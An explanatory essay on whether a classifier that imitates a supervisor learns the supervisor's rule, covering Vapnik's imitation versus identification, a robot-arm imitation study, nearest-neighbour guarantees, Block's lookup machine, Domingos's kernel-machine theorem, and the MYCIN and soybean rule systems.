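# Does a classifier trained to imitate a supervisor learn how the supervisor works?

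## Imitating a supervisor and identifying its rule

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into "cancer" and "no cancer". In supervised learning, an algorithm builds the sorting rule from examples, each an input paired with an answer. The supervisor is whatever supplies the answers, such as a doctor, a statute, a chess program or another trained model. Much of machine learning is copying in this sense. Arbital's *How common is imitation?* points out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators. An imitator that gives the supervisor's answers may have learned the supervisor's rule, or some other rule that gives the same answers on the examples.

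A simulated robot arm learned a different rule from its teacher's. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to the MetaFine Open Competition, a contest in fine manipulation. In one task the arm had to toggle a red or a blue switch. The teacher was a script that read the exact position of every object from the simulator. The student was a neural network that received a camera image from the robot's hand, the positions of the joints and a code for the instruction. The script always began its push 4 cm above the contact point, so "move 4 cm" and "push to the switch" fitted the demonstrations equally well, and the student learned to move 4 cm.

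This worked most of the time. But the student, unlike the script, sometimes hovered in slightly the wrong place. A 10 mm error before the push then became an 11 mm error at the end, enough to miss the contact that the competition required. The error carried through almost unchanged, as it would if the student made a fixed stroke; a network that steered towards the switch would have corrected at least part of it. The team then made the script start its push anywhere from 2.5 to 7 cm away, with a few millimetres of sideways jitter, and the student began to take the height from the image. Successes in local trials rose from 439 to 497 out of 500. It is unclear how much of that gain came from varying the distance, because the team also doubled the data and shortened the script's pauses, which had caused about a third of the failures.

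### Vapnik's two goals

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, drew the distinction that the robot illustrates. His model of learning, as Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, sets it out, has three parts:

- A generator produces inputs x, independently of one another, from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x).
- A supervisor returns an answer y to each x, according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), also fixed and unknown.
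- A learning machine can carry out any function f(x, α) from a given set. The symbol α stands for one setting of the machine's adjustable numbers.

Learning means choosing, on the strength of ℓ examples, the setting that best predicts the supervisor's answers.

The supervisor is represented by a distribution rather than a function because it can give different answers to the same x. A human expert may be inconsistent, or the supervisor may use information that x leaves out. Zhang and colleagues encountered the second problem in a task where a robot arm had to insert a letter-shaped peg into a slot. The supervisor was a script that held the seated peg still for 10 to 15 time steps before opening the gripper. The student had no memory and repeatedly saw nearly the same picture labeled "hold", so it could not tell when the wait was over. One network failed all 240 of its trials, typically by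 holding the peg until time ran out.

To compare settings, Vapnik needs a measure of error. A loss function Q(z, α) scores the machine's answer on one pair z = (x, y); in classification it is 0 if machine and supervisor agree and 1 if they differ. The risk is the average loss over everything the generator and supervisor might produce:

R(α) = ∫ Q(z, α) dP(z)

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(α) is the probability that the machine and the supervisor will disagree on the next case, whether or not the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is a doctor who overlooks a certain kind of tumour, the machine lowers its risk by overlooking it too. Researchers call agreement with the supervisor fidelity, even when the supervisor is wrong.

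The two goals then look like this, in the notation of Vapnik, in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*:

Imitation: R(αₗ) − R(α₀) ≤ ε

Identification: ‖f(x, αₗ) − f(x, α₀)‖ ≤ ε

Here αₗ is the setting that the machine chose using its ℓ examples, ε is a small tolerance, and the double bars stand for a distance between two functions. The symbol α₀ means something different in each formula. Classical statistics assumes that the supervisor's rule belongs to the machine's set of functions, so in the identification formula f(x, α₀) is that rule. In the imitation formula, α₀ is the setting with the lowest risk that the machine can reach, and the supervisor's rule may lie outside the set. A machine can therefore satisfy the imitation formula with a rule of the wrong form, or even with one that makes many errors, if every other available setting makes at least as many.

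A drawing in Vapnik's *Universal Learning Technology* shows a supervisor dividing points on a plane with a straight line, and a machine dividing them with a curve that looks nothing like the line. The machine's predictions are still not much worse than the supervisor's. The curve is therefore a failed estimate by the standards of classical statistics but a good approximation by those of learning theory.

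Vapnik had several reasons to prefer imitating a supervisor to identifying its rule. One is that identification has to determine a very large number of quantities. If ten numbers describe a function of one variable, an equally smooth function of six variables takes a million, and a digitised mammogram has far more than six variables. Another is that recovering a rule from its effects tends to be an ill-posed problem, in which a tiny error in the data can produce a large error in the solution. Vapnik (1999) notes in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that such problems arise when someone tries to infer unknown causes from known consequences. Estimating a probability density from data is one of them.

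When the goal is imitation, by contrast, the error rate on new cases can be bounded. With high probability, it is at most the error rate on the training examples plus a term that depends on the number of examples and the diversity of the set of functions. Vapnik measures diversity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions in the set can divide into two groups in every possible way (three, for straight lines on a plane). The bound holds even if the chosen function does not resemble the supervisor's. Cherkassky (2007) draws a practical principle from this, called "Keep-It-Direct", which advises against solving a harder problem as a step towards an easier one.

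There is some evidence that a method can be more accurate when it only has to label particular cases than when it has to produce a general rule. Vapnik reports a competition on predicting the biological activity of molecules, with 1,909 training examples, each described by 139,351 yes-or-no features. His method reached 74.5% accuracy when it had to produce a rule for all possible molecules, and 82.3% when it had to answer only for the 634 molecules in the test. This is one data set, reported by the inventor of the method, but the gain is large.

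Whether imitation is also sufficient depends on the use. A clinic that wants a second reader for mammograms of the kind it has always taken needs only good predictions. The restriction to one kind of input is part of the definition. *Statistical Learning Theory*, Veganzones's lecture slides on Vapnik's book, describes the imitator's aim as the best prediction of the supervisor's outputs "for a given G", that is, for one particular generator. In the robot example, the student's own actions broke this condition. Each small slip produced a starting position that the script had never shown, which changed the distribution of the student's inputs. More demonstrations of the same 4 cm push would not have helped.

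### Where the two goals meet

The gap between imitation and identification is narrower than the drawing of the line and the curve suggests, at least in some problems. Suppose the supervisor's answers are numbers and the loss is the squared difference between answer and prediction. Let r(x) be the supervisor's average answer to the input x. Writing y − f as (y − r) + (r − f) and squaring gives three terms. The mixed term averages to zero, because at each x the supervisor's deviations from its own average cancel out. What remains is

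R(α) = ∫ (y − r(x))² dP + ∫ (f(x, α) − r(x))² dP

The first integral measures how much the supervisor's answers vary around their average, r, and does not depend on α. The second is the mean squared distance between the machine's function and r. So if r is in the set of functions, an excess risk of ε means that the machine's function lies within √ε of r, and a machine that imitates the supervisor well also approximately identifies r.

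However, imitating the supervisor identifies its rule only if the distance between functions weights each input by how often it occurs. Vapnik's formula leaves the choice of distance open. If the distance is the largest difference over all possible inputs, a function can have a risk almost equal to the minimum and still be far from the supervisor's function.

Density estimation shows the same thing in another form. Here the machine has no answers to copy; it receives inputs and must estimate the density p(x, α₀) from which they came. The loss is −ln p(x, α), which is large when the machine gave a low density to something that happened. An inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, which Veganzones takes over from Vapnik, says that an excess loss of at most ε implies

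∫ |p(x, α) − p(x, α₀)| dx ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−ε))

The left side is the L1 distance, which runs from 0 for identical densities to 2 for densities that do not overlap. For ε = 0.01, the right side is about 0.2. An older bound, Pinsker's inequality, gives √(2ε), or about 0.14, and *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) finds it tighter for any excess loss up to 1.594. Under either bound, the density learned by a machine that predicts nearly as well as possible must be close to the true density.

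But two densities can be close in L1 distance and still differ greatly on rare inputs. Half the L1 distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. A distance of 0.2 therefore allows a difference of 0.1, so a kind of input that makes up less than a tenth of cases under one density could have zero probability under the other.

The log-loss does penalise a machine that gives such inputs too little probability, though only mildly. Take a kind of input that occurs once in a thousand cases, and a machine that puts it at once in a million and is otherwise right. Its excess loss is

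0.001 × ln(1000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.006

The machine is wrong by a factor of a thousand but still within the tolerance of 0.01. Similarly, a classifier that disagrees with the supervisor on every input of a kind that makes up 0.1% of cases loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Its outputs on inputs that never occur don't affect its accuracy at all.

### Three levels of agreement

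Imitation and identification both compare functions, meaning which answer goes with which input. The theory deliberately leaves out the steps by which a system reaches the answer. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), a recent primer on the theory, states that only predictive power at test time matters, and that insight from the form of the predictor is irrelevant. The supervisor in the model also supplies only answers. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) later proposed a different kind of training, in which a teacher adds explanations to the answers.

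Adding the steps gives three levels at which an imitator can match its supervisor:

- *Same answers on usual inputs.* The imitator agrees with the supervisor on the kind of cases that the training distribution produces. This is Vapnik's imitation.
- *Same function.* The imitator agrees on every possible input, common or not. This is identification in its strict sense.
- *Same procedure.* The imitator also gets from input to answer by the same steps.

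Two systems that use the same procedure compute the same function, and two systems that compute the same function give the same answers on usual inputs. But giving the same answers on usual inputs doesn't guarantee that they compute the same function, and computing the same function doesn't guarantee that they use the same procedure. An example with four inputs is enough to show both.

Suppose each input has two features, A and B, each of which is true or false. The supervisor reads A, reports it, and ignores B. In the training data, A and B are both true in half the cases and both false in the other half. One possible imitator reads and reports B instead. Another checks two cases, "A and B" and "A and not B", and answers "true" if either holds.

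A third imitator comes from actually training a neural network. The simplest artificial neuron, as Vapnik's book describes it, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold, and gives +1 if the total is above zero and −1 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt's training rule of the 1960s starts with all weights at zero. If the total has the correct sign, the rule leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies each input by the correct answer, +1 or −1, and adds the result to that input's weight.

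True is coded as +1 and false as −1, the threshold is fixed at zero, and both weights start at 0. The first example has both features true and the correct answer +1. Its total is 0, which does not count as correct, so the weights become 1 and 1. The example with both features false then has a total of −2, which has the right sign, so training ends after one correction. If only one of A and B is true, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the neuron outputs "false", so its rule is "A and B".

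| A | B | Share of training cases | Supervisor: read A | Read B | Trained neuron | Two-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | half | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | half | false | false | false | false |
| true | false | none | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | none | false | true | false | false |
| *Highest level reached* | | | | *same answers on usual inputs* | *same answers on usual inputs* | *same function* |

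The examples did not favour "A and B" over the alternatives. The neuron computes "A and B" because, by convention, a total of exactly zero counts as −1. With the opposite convention, the same training would have produced "A or B". When the examples fit more than one rule, something else in the machine determines which rule it learns, and here that was a detail no one would think of as a belief about the task.

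A modern neural network connects many such units in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. The units usually replace the hard threshold with a smoother function, which lets an algorithm called back-propagation adjust all the weights together. The robot's network has 19 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can read its rule from them the way one can read "A and B" from two weights and a threshold.

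### Telling the levels apart

Researchers usually check a trained model by its accuracy, the share of examples on which it gives the supervisor's answer. A model can reach 100% accuracy on its training examples (training accuracy) by storing them, so researchers hold back some examples and measure accuracy on those (test accuracy). High test accuracy shows that the model generalises, meaning that it handles cases it has not seen.

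Researchers usually draw the test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, though. A and B still coincide in such a test set, so every imitator in the table scores 100%. Test accuracy rules out a model that only memorized the training examples, but it doesn't distinguish a model that reads A from one that reads B. Telling them apart requires a dedicated test set, with cases in which only one part of the supervisor's rule decides the answer. The two rows that never occur in training are such cases. The imitator that reads B gets neither right, the trained neuron gets one, and the two-case rule gets both. Researchers need to know the supervisor's rule, or at least have a good guess at it, to build such a test set, so supervisors with a known rule make the best experiments.

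The two-case rule and the supervisor give the same answer to every question, so comparing their answers cannot tell them apart. Researchers have to look for evidence inside the system, and they have two main tools for doing so.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as the value of B, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on fresh cases, the information is present in that activity. But if A equals B in all of the probe's training cases, the probe will seem to find B in a network that represents only A, so the probe, like the accuracy test, needs the unusual inputs where A and B differ. A network may also contain information that it doesn't use to produce its answers.

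An intervention addresses the second problem. The researcher changes some of the network's activity or weights and observes which outputs change. The two-case rule computes an intermediate value, "A and B". If both features are true and the researcher forces that value to "false", the output changes from "true" to "false". The supervisor computes no such value, so the researcher can't make the same change to it. The intervention therefore shows that the two systems use different procedures to compute the same function.

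How different two procedures are depends partly on how finely they are described. The robot's script looked up the switch's position in the simulator, while the student had to estimate it from an image, so at that level of detail their procedures would differ however good the student became. Both could follow the coarser procedure "find the distance to the switch, then move that far". The student that always moved 4 cm did not follow even that. The retrained student may have, but its 497 successes in 500 trials are evidence about its answers over a wider range of starts, and nobody reported an intervention on its internal estimate of the distance. Whether a student at that stage knows the script's rule depends on how knowledge is defined. Some definitions are based on the internal causes of the answers, and others on the answers themselves or on the information in the system and how the system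 uses it.

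## Nearest-neighbour classifiers: stored answers and no rule

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the supervisor's answers and reuses them for similar cases. Its whole procedure fits in a few lines, so we can see how it works without a probe. The procedure never forms a rule about the task, so a definition of knowledge under which this classifier knows the supervisor's rule needs justification.

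Training consists of saving the examples. For each new case, the program then takes three steps:

1. Measure the distance from the new case to every stored case.
2. Pick the closest stored case, or the k closest, where k is a number that the designer fixed beforehand.
3. Give the label of the closest case, or the majority label among the k.

The designer also chooses how to measure distance. For numerical inputs it is often the straight-line distance, and for yes-or-no features it can be the number of features on which two cases differ. Wilson (1972) credits the idea of nearest-neighbour classification to Fix and Hodges, who suggested it in 1952.

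### What unlimited data guarantees

The method looks crude, but it comes with a strong guarantee. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with two classes and unlimited examples, the error rate R of the single nearest neighbour satisfies

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Here R* is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. It is above zero if the supervisor sometimes gives different answers to the same input, because no fixed answer can then be right every time.

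Suppose the supervisor gives its less common answer to an input x with probability r. The best possible classifier always gives the more common answer, so it is wrong with probability r, and its average error over all inputs, R*, is the average of r. With unlimited examples, the closest stored case is practically identical to x, so its label is like a second, independent answer from the supervisor to the same question. The nearest-neighbour classifier errs when the two answers differ, which has probability 2r(1 − r). Averaged over all inputs, this is 2R* minus twice the average of r². The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the error is at most 2R* − 2R*², the upper bound. Cover and Hart's proof assumed some conditions on the distribution of cases; Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the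 result holds without them.

If R* = 0.05, the error lies between 5% and 9.5%. It is 9.5% when the supervisor gives the rarer answer 5% of the time on every input, because either the stored label or the new answer can be the rarer one. It is 5% when the supervisor is perfectly consistent on nine tenths of the inputs and tosses a coin on the rest. If the supervisor is slightly inconsistent everywhere, taking the majority answer from the three closest cases reduces the error from 9.5% to about 5.7%. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised the bound as saying that half the classification information in an infinite sample is in the nearest neighbour.

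If R* = 0, the upper bound is also zero, so the classifier imitates the supervisor perfectly in the limit, however complicated the supervisor's rule is. But the program after a million examples is the same as after ten, with a longer list of stored examples. Perfect imitation in Vapnik's sense therefore doesn't require the imitator to form a rule.

### Two supervisors and ten features

The theorem describes a limit and doesn't cover cases that have no near-identical stored case. A small example shows how much can go wrong with such cases. Suppose each case has ten features, each on or off, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. The classifier stores all of them with the supervisor's labels, except the one it has to classify. (If it stored that one too, it would copy the right answer, whatever the supervisor's rule.) The missing case's nearest neighbours are the ten stored cases that differ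 from it in exactly one feature, and they vote on its label.

Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" if features 1 and 2 are both on. Changing any of the other eight features leaves the right answer as it was, so at least eight of the ten votes are correct:

| Features 1 and 2 in the missing case | Number of cases | Correct answer | Votes for yes | Votes for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 256 | yes | 8 | 2 |
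| one on | 512 | no | 1 | 9 |
| both off | 256 | no | 0 | 10 |

The classifier gets all 1,024 cases right. Suppose instead that the supervisor answers "yes" when an odd number of features is on. Changing any single feature then changes the correct answer, so all ten neighbours of each case have the opposite label, and the classifier gets all 1,024 cases wrong. Yet the odd-number rule takes no longer to state, and the supervisor is just as consistent.

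The program, the number of examples and the amount of noise are the same for both supervisors, but the distance measure suits only one of their rules. Counting differing features assumes that cases with few differences usually have the same answer, which is true of the two-feature rule but false for every case under the odd-number rule. The method would work for both rules if the 45 cases that differ in exactly two features voted instead. The vote would always be right for the odd-number rule, because changing two features doesn't affect whether the number is odd or even. It would also be right for the two-feature rule, by 28 to 17 at the closest. But nobody would choose to ignore the ten most similar cases unless they already suspected something about the supervisor.

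Every distance measure makes some assumption about how the supervisor treats missing cases. If two supervisors agree on 1,023 cases and disagree only on the last, and that last case is missing, the classifier stores the same examples for both. It therefore gives the same answer for both on the missing case and is wrong about one of them. The same is true of any imitator that learns only from examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier's assumption lies in its distance measure, just as the assumption of the small neuron trained on features A and B lay in its convention for a total of exactly zero.

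Even where the classifier is always right, its internal structure is nothing like the supervisor's rule. Each stored label affects the answers to only ten cases. A programmer can make a program with an explicit rule check features 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2 by editing one number, but the same change to the classifier would require relabelling 256 stored cases. The philosopher Gareth Evans drew a similar contrast with an imaginary language of a hundred sentences. Accuracy on held-out cases, which is 100% here, does not show this difference in structure.

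### Block's lookup machine

With ten features, "unlimited data" means a table of 1,024 rows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked what would follow if such a table existed for human conversation. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

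Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a very large team listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but any clever pun it prints is one that somebody on the team thought of, and Block holds that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

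Block compares this with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. His moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he can play. Block concludes that two systems could match in everything they do and would do even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on the processing inside.

The obvious objection is the table's size. Block himself roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful estimate. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words, and still found about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. For fifty exchanges, he estimates that the table would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, though his figure for one turn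 implies more. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atom.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) considers communication time as well as storage. His *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarizes the result and puts the limit at a few seconds.

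Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence consists in giving sensible replies. That is a good objection to a definition, but it leaves open whether sensible replies are evidence of something more than a table. For real systems they can be very strong evidence, because the table would be too large to store.

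Arithmetic shows more clearly than conversation why correct answers can require a method and not just a table of stored answers. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* describes a room where a person who cannot add produces sums of twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. A table of all such sums would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any book that could exist must break the problem into parts. It might use column addition with a small table for single digits, or store the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers and combine those. Correct answers to arbitrary questions therefore show that the book contains some way of adding, but they don't show which one it uses.

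This inference needs a premise about the inside of the system, that it is smaller than the table. Block points out that anyone who adds a condition on processing to the definition of intelligence has conceded his main point. The premise is also little help when there are few possible questions. The robot's network, with its 19 million adjustable numbers, would have ample room for the 1,024 answers in the ten-feature example.

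McDermott has another objection, which would apply even if the table existed. A programmer could produce the table from an intelligent program by purely automatic steps, as a kind of optimisation, and McDermott argues that the table should then have whatever mental states the program had. In the ten-feature example, the programmer would run the rule "features 1 and 2" on every case and keep only the results. Block thinks the table's origin doesn't matter, because its processing is so elementary that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. They disagree about whether a system can keep its knowledge when someone replaces its steps with their precomputed results, and no further answers from the table could settle this.

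### Networks as comparisons with stored examples

A trained neural network keeps no list of examples, so it seems to be the opposite of a lookup table. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that the difference is smaller than it looks. His theorem covers models trained by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It says that the trained model's output for an input x is approximately

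y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x is to xᵢ, aᵢ is that example's weight, and b is the model's output before training. A kernel machine is an older kind of program with this form. It resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, except that many stored examples can contribute to an answer, each according to its similarity to x.

The formula comes from following the output for one input, x, through training. An input's gradient lists how much its output would rise if each weight rose slightly. When training corrects the output for an example xᵢ, it moves the weights along that example's gradient. This also moves the output for x, by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If the same weights matter for both inputs, the output for x moves a lot. The final output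 is the initial one plus all these movements. K(x, xᵢ) is the sum of the dot products over training, and aᵢ is the average strength of the correction.

The neuron trained on A and B is a simple case of the same idea, though it used Rosenblatt's rule instead of gradient descent. Its weights started at zero, and its only correction added the example "both true" to them. Its total for any input is therefore the dot product with that example, which is 2 if the input matches it, 0 if one feature differs and −2 if both do. The neuron can be described as comparing inputs with a stored example, but it also follows a rule, because it computes "A and B" on all four possible inputs.

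Domingos draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem. He thinks it casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data, and helps explain why the networks fail on inputs far from their training examples. His conclusion has several problems.

The weights aᵢ depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. An ordinary kernel machine fixes the weight of each example before it sees the new case. If the weights can change with every case, the form of the equation rules out almost nothing. In the odd-number example, giving all ten neighbours a negative weight would turn every wrong answer into a right one. Any limits the theorem places on networks must therefore come from how training sets the weights. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence on x difficult to interpret. They note that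 the change in the output at any one moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, with weights that are the same for every x, but that K itself changes from one moment to the next.

Training also partly determines K. The designer of a nearest-neighbour classifier fixes the distance in advance, whereas the gradients in K depend on weights that the examples have changed. Domingos correctly describes these gradients as features of a predefined function, but training determines the weights at which they are calculated. Two inputs can then count as similar even if they look very different. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave can count as similar however far apart they are.

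The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues extended it to finite steps, adding an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. They could not derive a version for Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent.

Their experiments test whether networks can learn the odd-number rule after all. The task was to fill in a shape given only its outline. A program can solve it by moving along each row of the image and colouring a point if the number of outline points so far is odd. In a one-dimensional version, each row had 128 positions, ten of them marked, and the network saw 10,000 of roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ possible rows. The team designed a network that could compute the rule exactly and trained it from random weights. Its success depended heavily on the design:

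- With a width of eight or more, it found an exact solution. After training on rows with ten marks, it had an error of 10⁻⁷ on 100,000 rows with twenty.
- With a smaller width, it failed unless training started very near a solution worked out by hand, although a width of two is enough in principle.
- With a slightly larger filter in one layer, it failed at every width.
- With many extra layers, it found an approximate solution, whose error rose from about 0.001 on rows with ten marks to 0.01 on rows with twenty.

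A standard image network trained on 10,000 two-dimensional shapes reached 99.8% overlap with the correct filling on similar shapes. On a much more convoluted shape, the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had not learned the general rule.

Courtois and colleagues read these results as support for Domingos's view that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. Extrapolation clearly isn't guaranteed, but the network of width eight did extrapolate, from about one in 20 billion of the possible rows to rows with twice as many marks. The failures don't follow from the theorem either. In a smaller task, plain gradient descent handled two marks perfectly but lost accuracy on new rows when there were more. Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, fixed the problem. The width of a layer and the method of training helped determine which supervisor's rule the network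 could learn from the examples, as the choice of distance does for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

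## Rule-based systems: medical rules, soybean diagnoses and cloned pilots

Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no rules to compare with the supervisor's, a rule-based system consists mostly of a list of rules that an expert can read and accept or reject. Even a list that gives the supervisor's answers and has the supervisor's approval may not contain the supervisor's reasons.

### How MYCIN's rules worked

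MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Physicians and programmers wrote its rules together; no algorithm learned them from cases. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) examines one rule in detail. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, MYCIN concludes that the possible causes include *E. coli* (with a certainty factor of 0.4) and *Klebsiella* (0.2).

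A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them into x + y(1 − x). A rule about low white blood cell counts gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.75. If a patient clearly met the conditions of both this rule and the one with a factor of 0.4, the combined factor would be 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.85. Clancey found that in rules about causes, the factors generally combine an organism's probability with how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment. Nobody can recover the two parts from the number.

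MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as finding the cause of an infection. It takes each rule that draws a conclusion about the cause and checks the rule's conditions, either by applying other rules or by asking the physician. In one consultation, a question was whether the patient was a "compromised host" (had weakened defences). A physician who typed WHY saw the reasoning behind the question: a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed and so has not received steroids, which means the meningitis rule does not apply.

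Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts to add rules. He demonstrated it by deleting a rule from MYCIN and then playing the expert who has to repair the damage:

1. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of an infection. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing.
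2. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had led to *Pseudomonas*. The rule applies only if the organism's family is unknown, and the expert said that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae.
3. No rule could do so for this patient, so the expert typed one. If the infection is primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, the family is Enterobacteriaceae, with a factor of 0.8.
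4. TEIRESIAS compared this with similar rules, most of which also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. It proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, and the expert agreed.
5. MYCIN ran the case again and named the right three bacteria.

The new rule's third condition came from a pattern in the existing rules, so the rule is not a transcript of what the expert had in mind beforehand. Davis notes that an expert who writes a rule may be putting into words something that nobody had isolated before. TEIRESIAS also required a reason for the change and stored it with the author's name and the date. The expert's reason was that MYCIN had failed to work out the family, which explains why the program needed the rule but not why the rule is medically sound.

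### The reason behind the tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. Early on, he had trouble with a simple rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8. The rule exists because the drug binds in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. It gives the physician's answer, but MYCIN contains neither the chemistry nor the goal of avoiding blackened teeth.

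The omission makes no difference for most patients. But if a child has an infection that could be fatal without tetracycline, a physician who knows the reason for the rule can see that survival matters more than discoloured teeth and prescribe the drug. MYCIN's rule still forbids it. So the rule gives the same answers as the physician on usual inputs but does not compute the same function.

A programmer could bring the two functions closer by adding an exception for life-threatening infections, and enough exceptions might make them equal on every case anyone had thought of. The physician, however, can derive an exception when one is needed. Clancey's example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to catch it, but unusual winds had carried the organisms to the city. A rule that relies on the patient's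 travels misses these cases, but someone who understands how the infection spreads can account for them.

The physician may not always reason through the effects on bones and teeth, the steps that MYCIN skips. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. The intermediate steps are the same for nearly every child, so the physician doesn't need to repeat them. In ordinary cases, then, "young child, no tetracycline" may fairly describe the physician's procedure too. But when a case is unusual, the physician can go back to reasoning through the intermediate steps, and MYCIN can't.

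Other rules contain more of the expert's procedure than they appear to. One rule about alcoholism and meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 so that the program won't ask whether a small child drinks, not because age is evidence about the bacteria. The rule's first three conditions make MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis, and whether it is bacterial, before it considers particular organisms. All five conditions look alike in the rule's text, so a reader would have to know what its writers intended to tell which are evidence, which prevent silly questions and which control the order of work.

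Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make this structure explicit. They put diseases and findings into hierarchies and labelled the links between them, so that the program could distinguish a cause from a subtype. They wrote the strategy separately, as general rules that name no disease. Under one of these rules, the program pursues any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up the organisms labelled "unusual causes" and considers each one. It first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, as a physician would, and only then asks about specific findings such as a low white cell count. The work took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because nobody had recorded the purpose of each condition in the rules.

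NEOMYCIN is closer to the physician's procedure because it makes the order of reasoning explicit. But like the other systems Clancey compared, it doesn't store the causal models or studies that justify its rules.

He had considered rewriting the rules to follow the course of an infection, from its entry into the body to the symptoms, but argued that this would often make diagnosis worse. A physician usually can't observe how the bacteria got in and tends to infer it from the diagnosis. Rules with all the causal steps would explain more but would be less like the expert's ordinary reasoning.

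Whether any of this is a fault in MYCIN depends on the program's purpose. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, points out that a consultation program need not be a psychological model of a human, and MYCIN gave good advice without being one. It is a mistake, though, to call the list of rules the program's knowledge, as Clancey did when he labelled his printout "What Mycin Knows". His *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) proposes a more accurate label, "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

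### Rules induced from soybean cases

If experts have trouble stating their rules, a program may be able to infer them from the experts' decisions. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for identifying 15 soybean diseases from 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. One set came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program called AQ11 induced the other from 290 diagnosed cases.

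AQ11 starts with one case of a disease and searches for a combination of conditions that fits this case but no case of another disease. The combination usually fits several more cases of the same disease. The program sets aside every case that the combination fits, picks one of the remaining cases of the disease and repeats the search. For each disease, it ends up with a list of alternative rules, each made up of conditions that must all be met.

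On 340 further cases, the induced rules ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, compared with about 72% for the pathologist's rules. The pathologist's own account of how to diagnose soybeans therefore matched specialists' diagnoses less often than rules induced by a program with no knowledge of plants.

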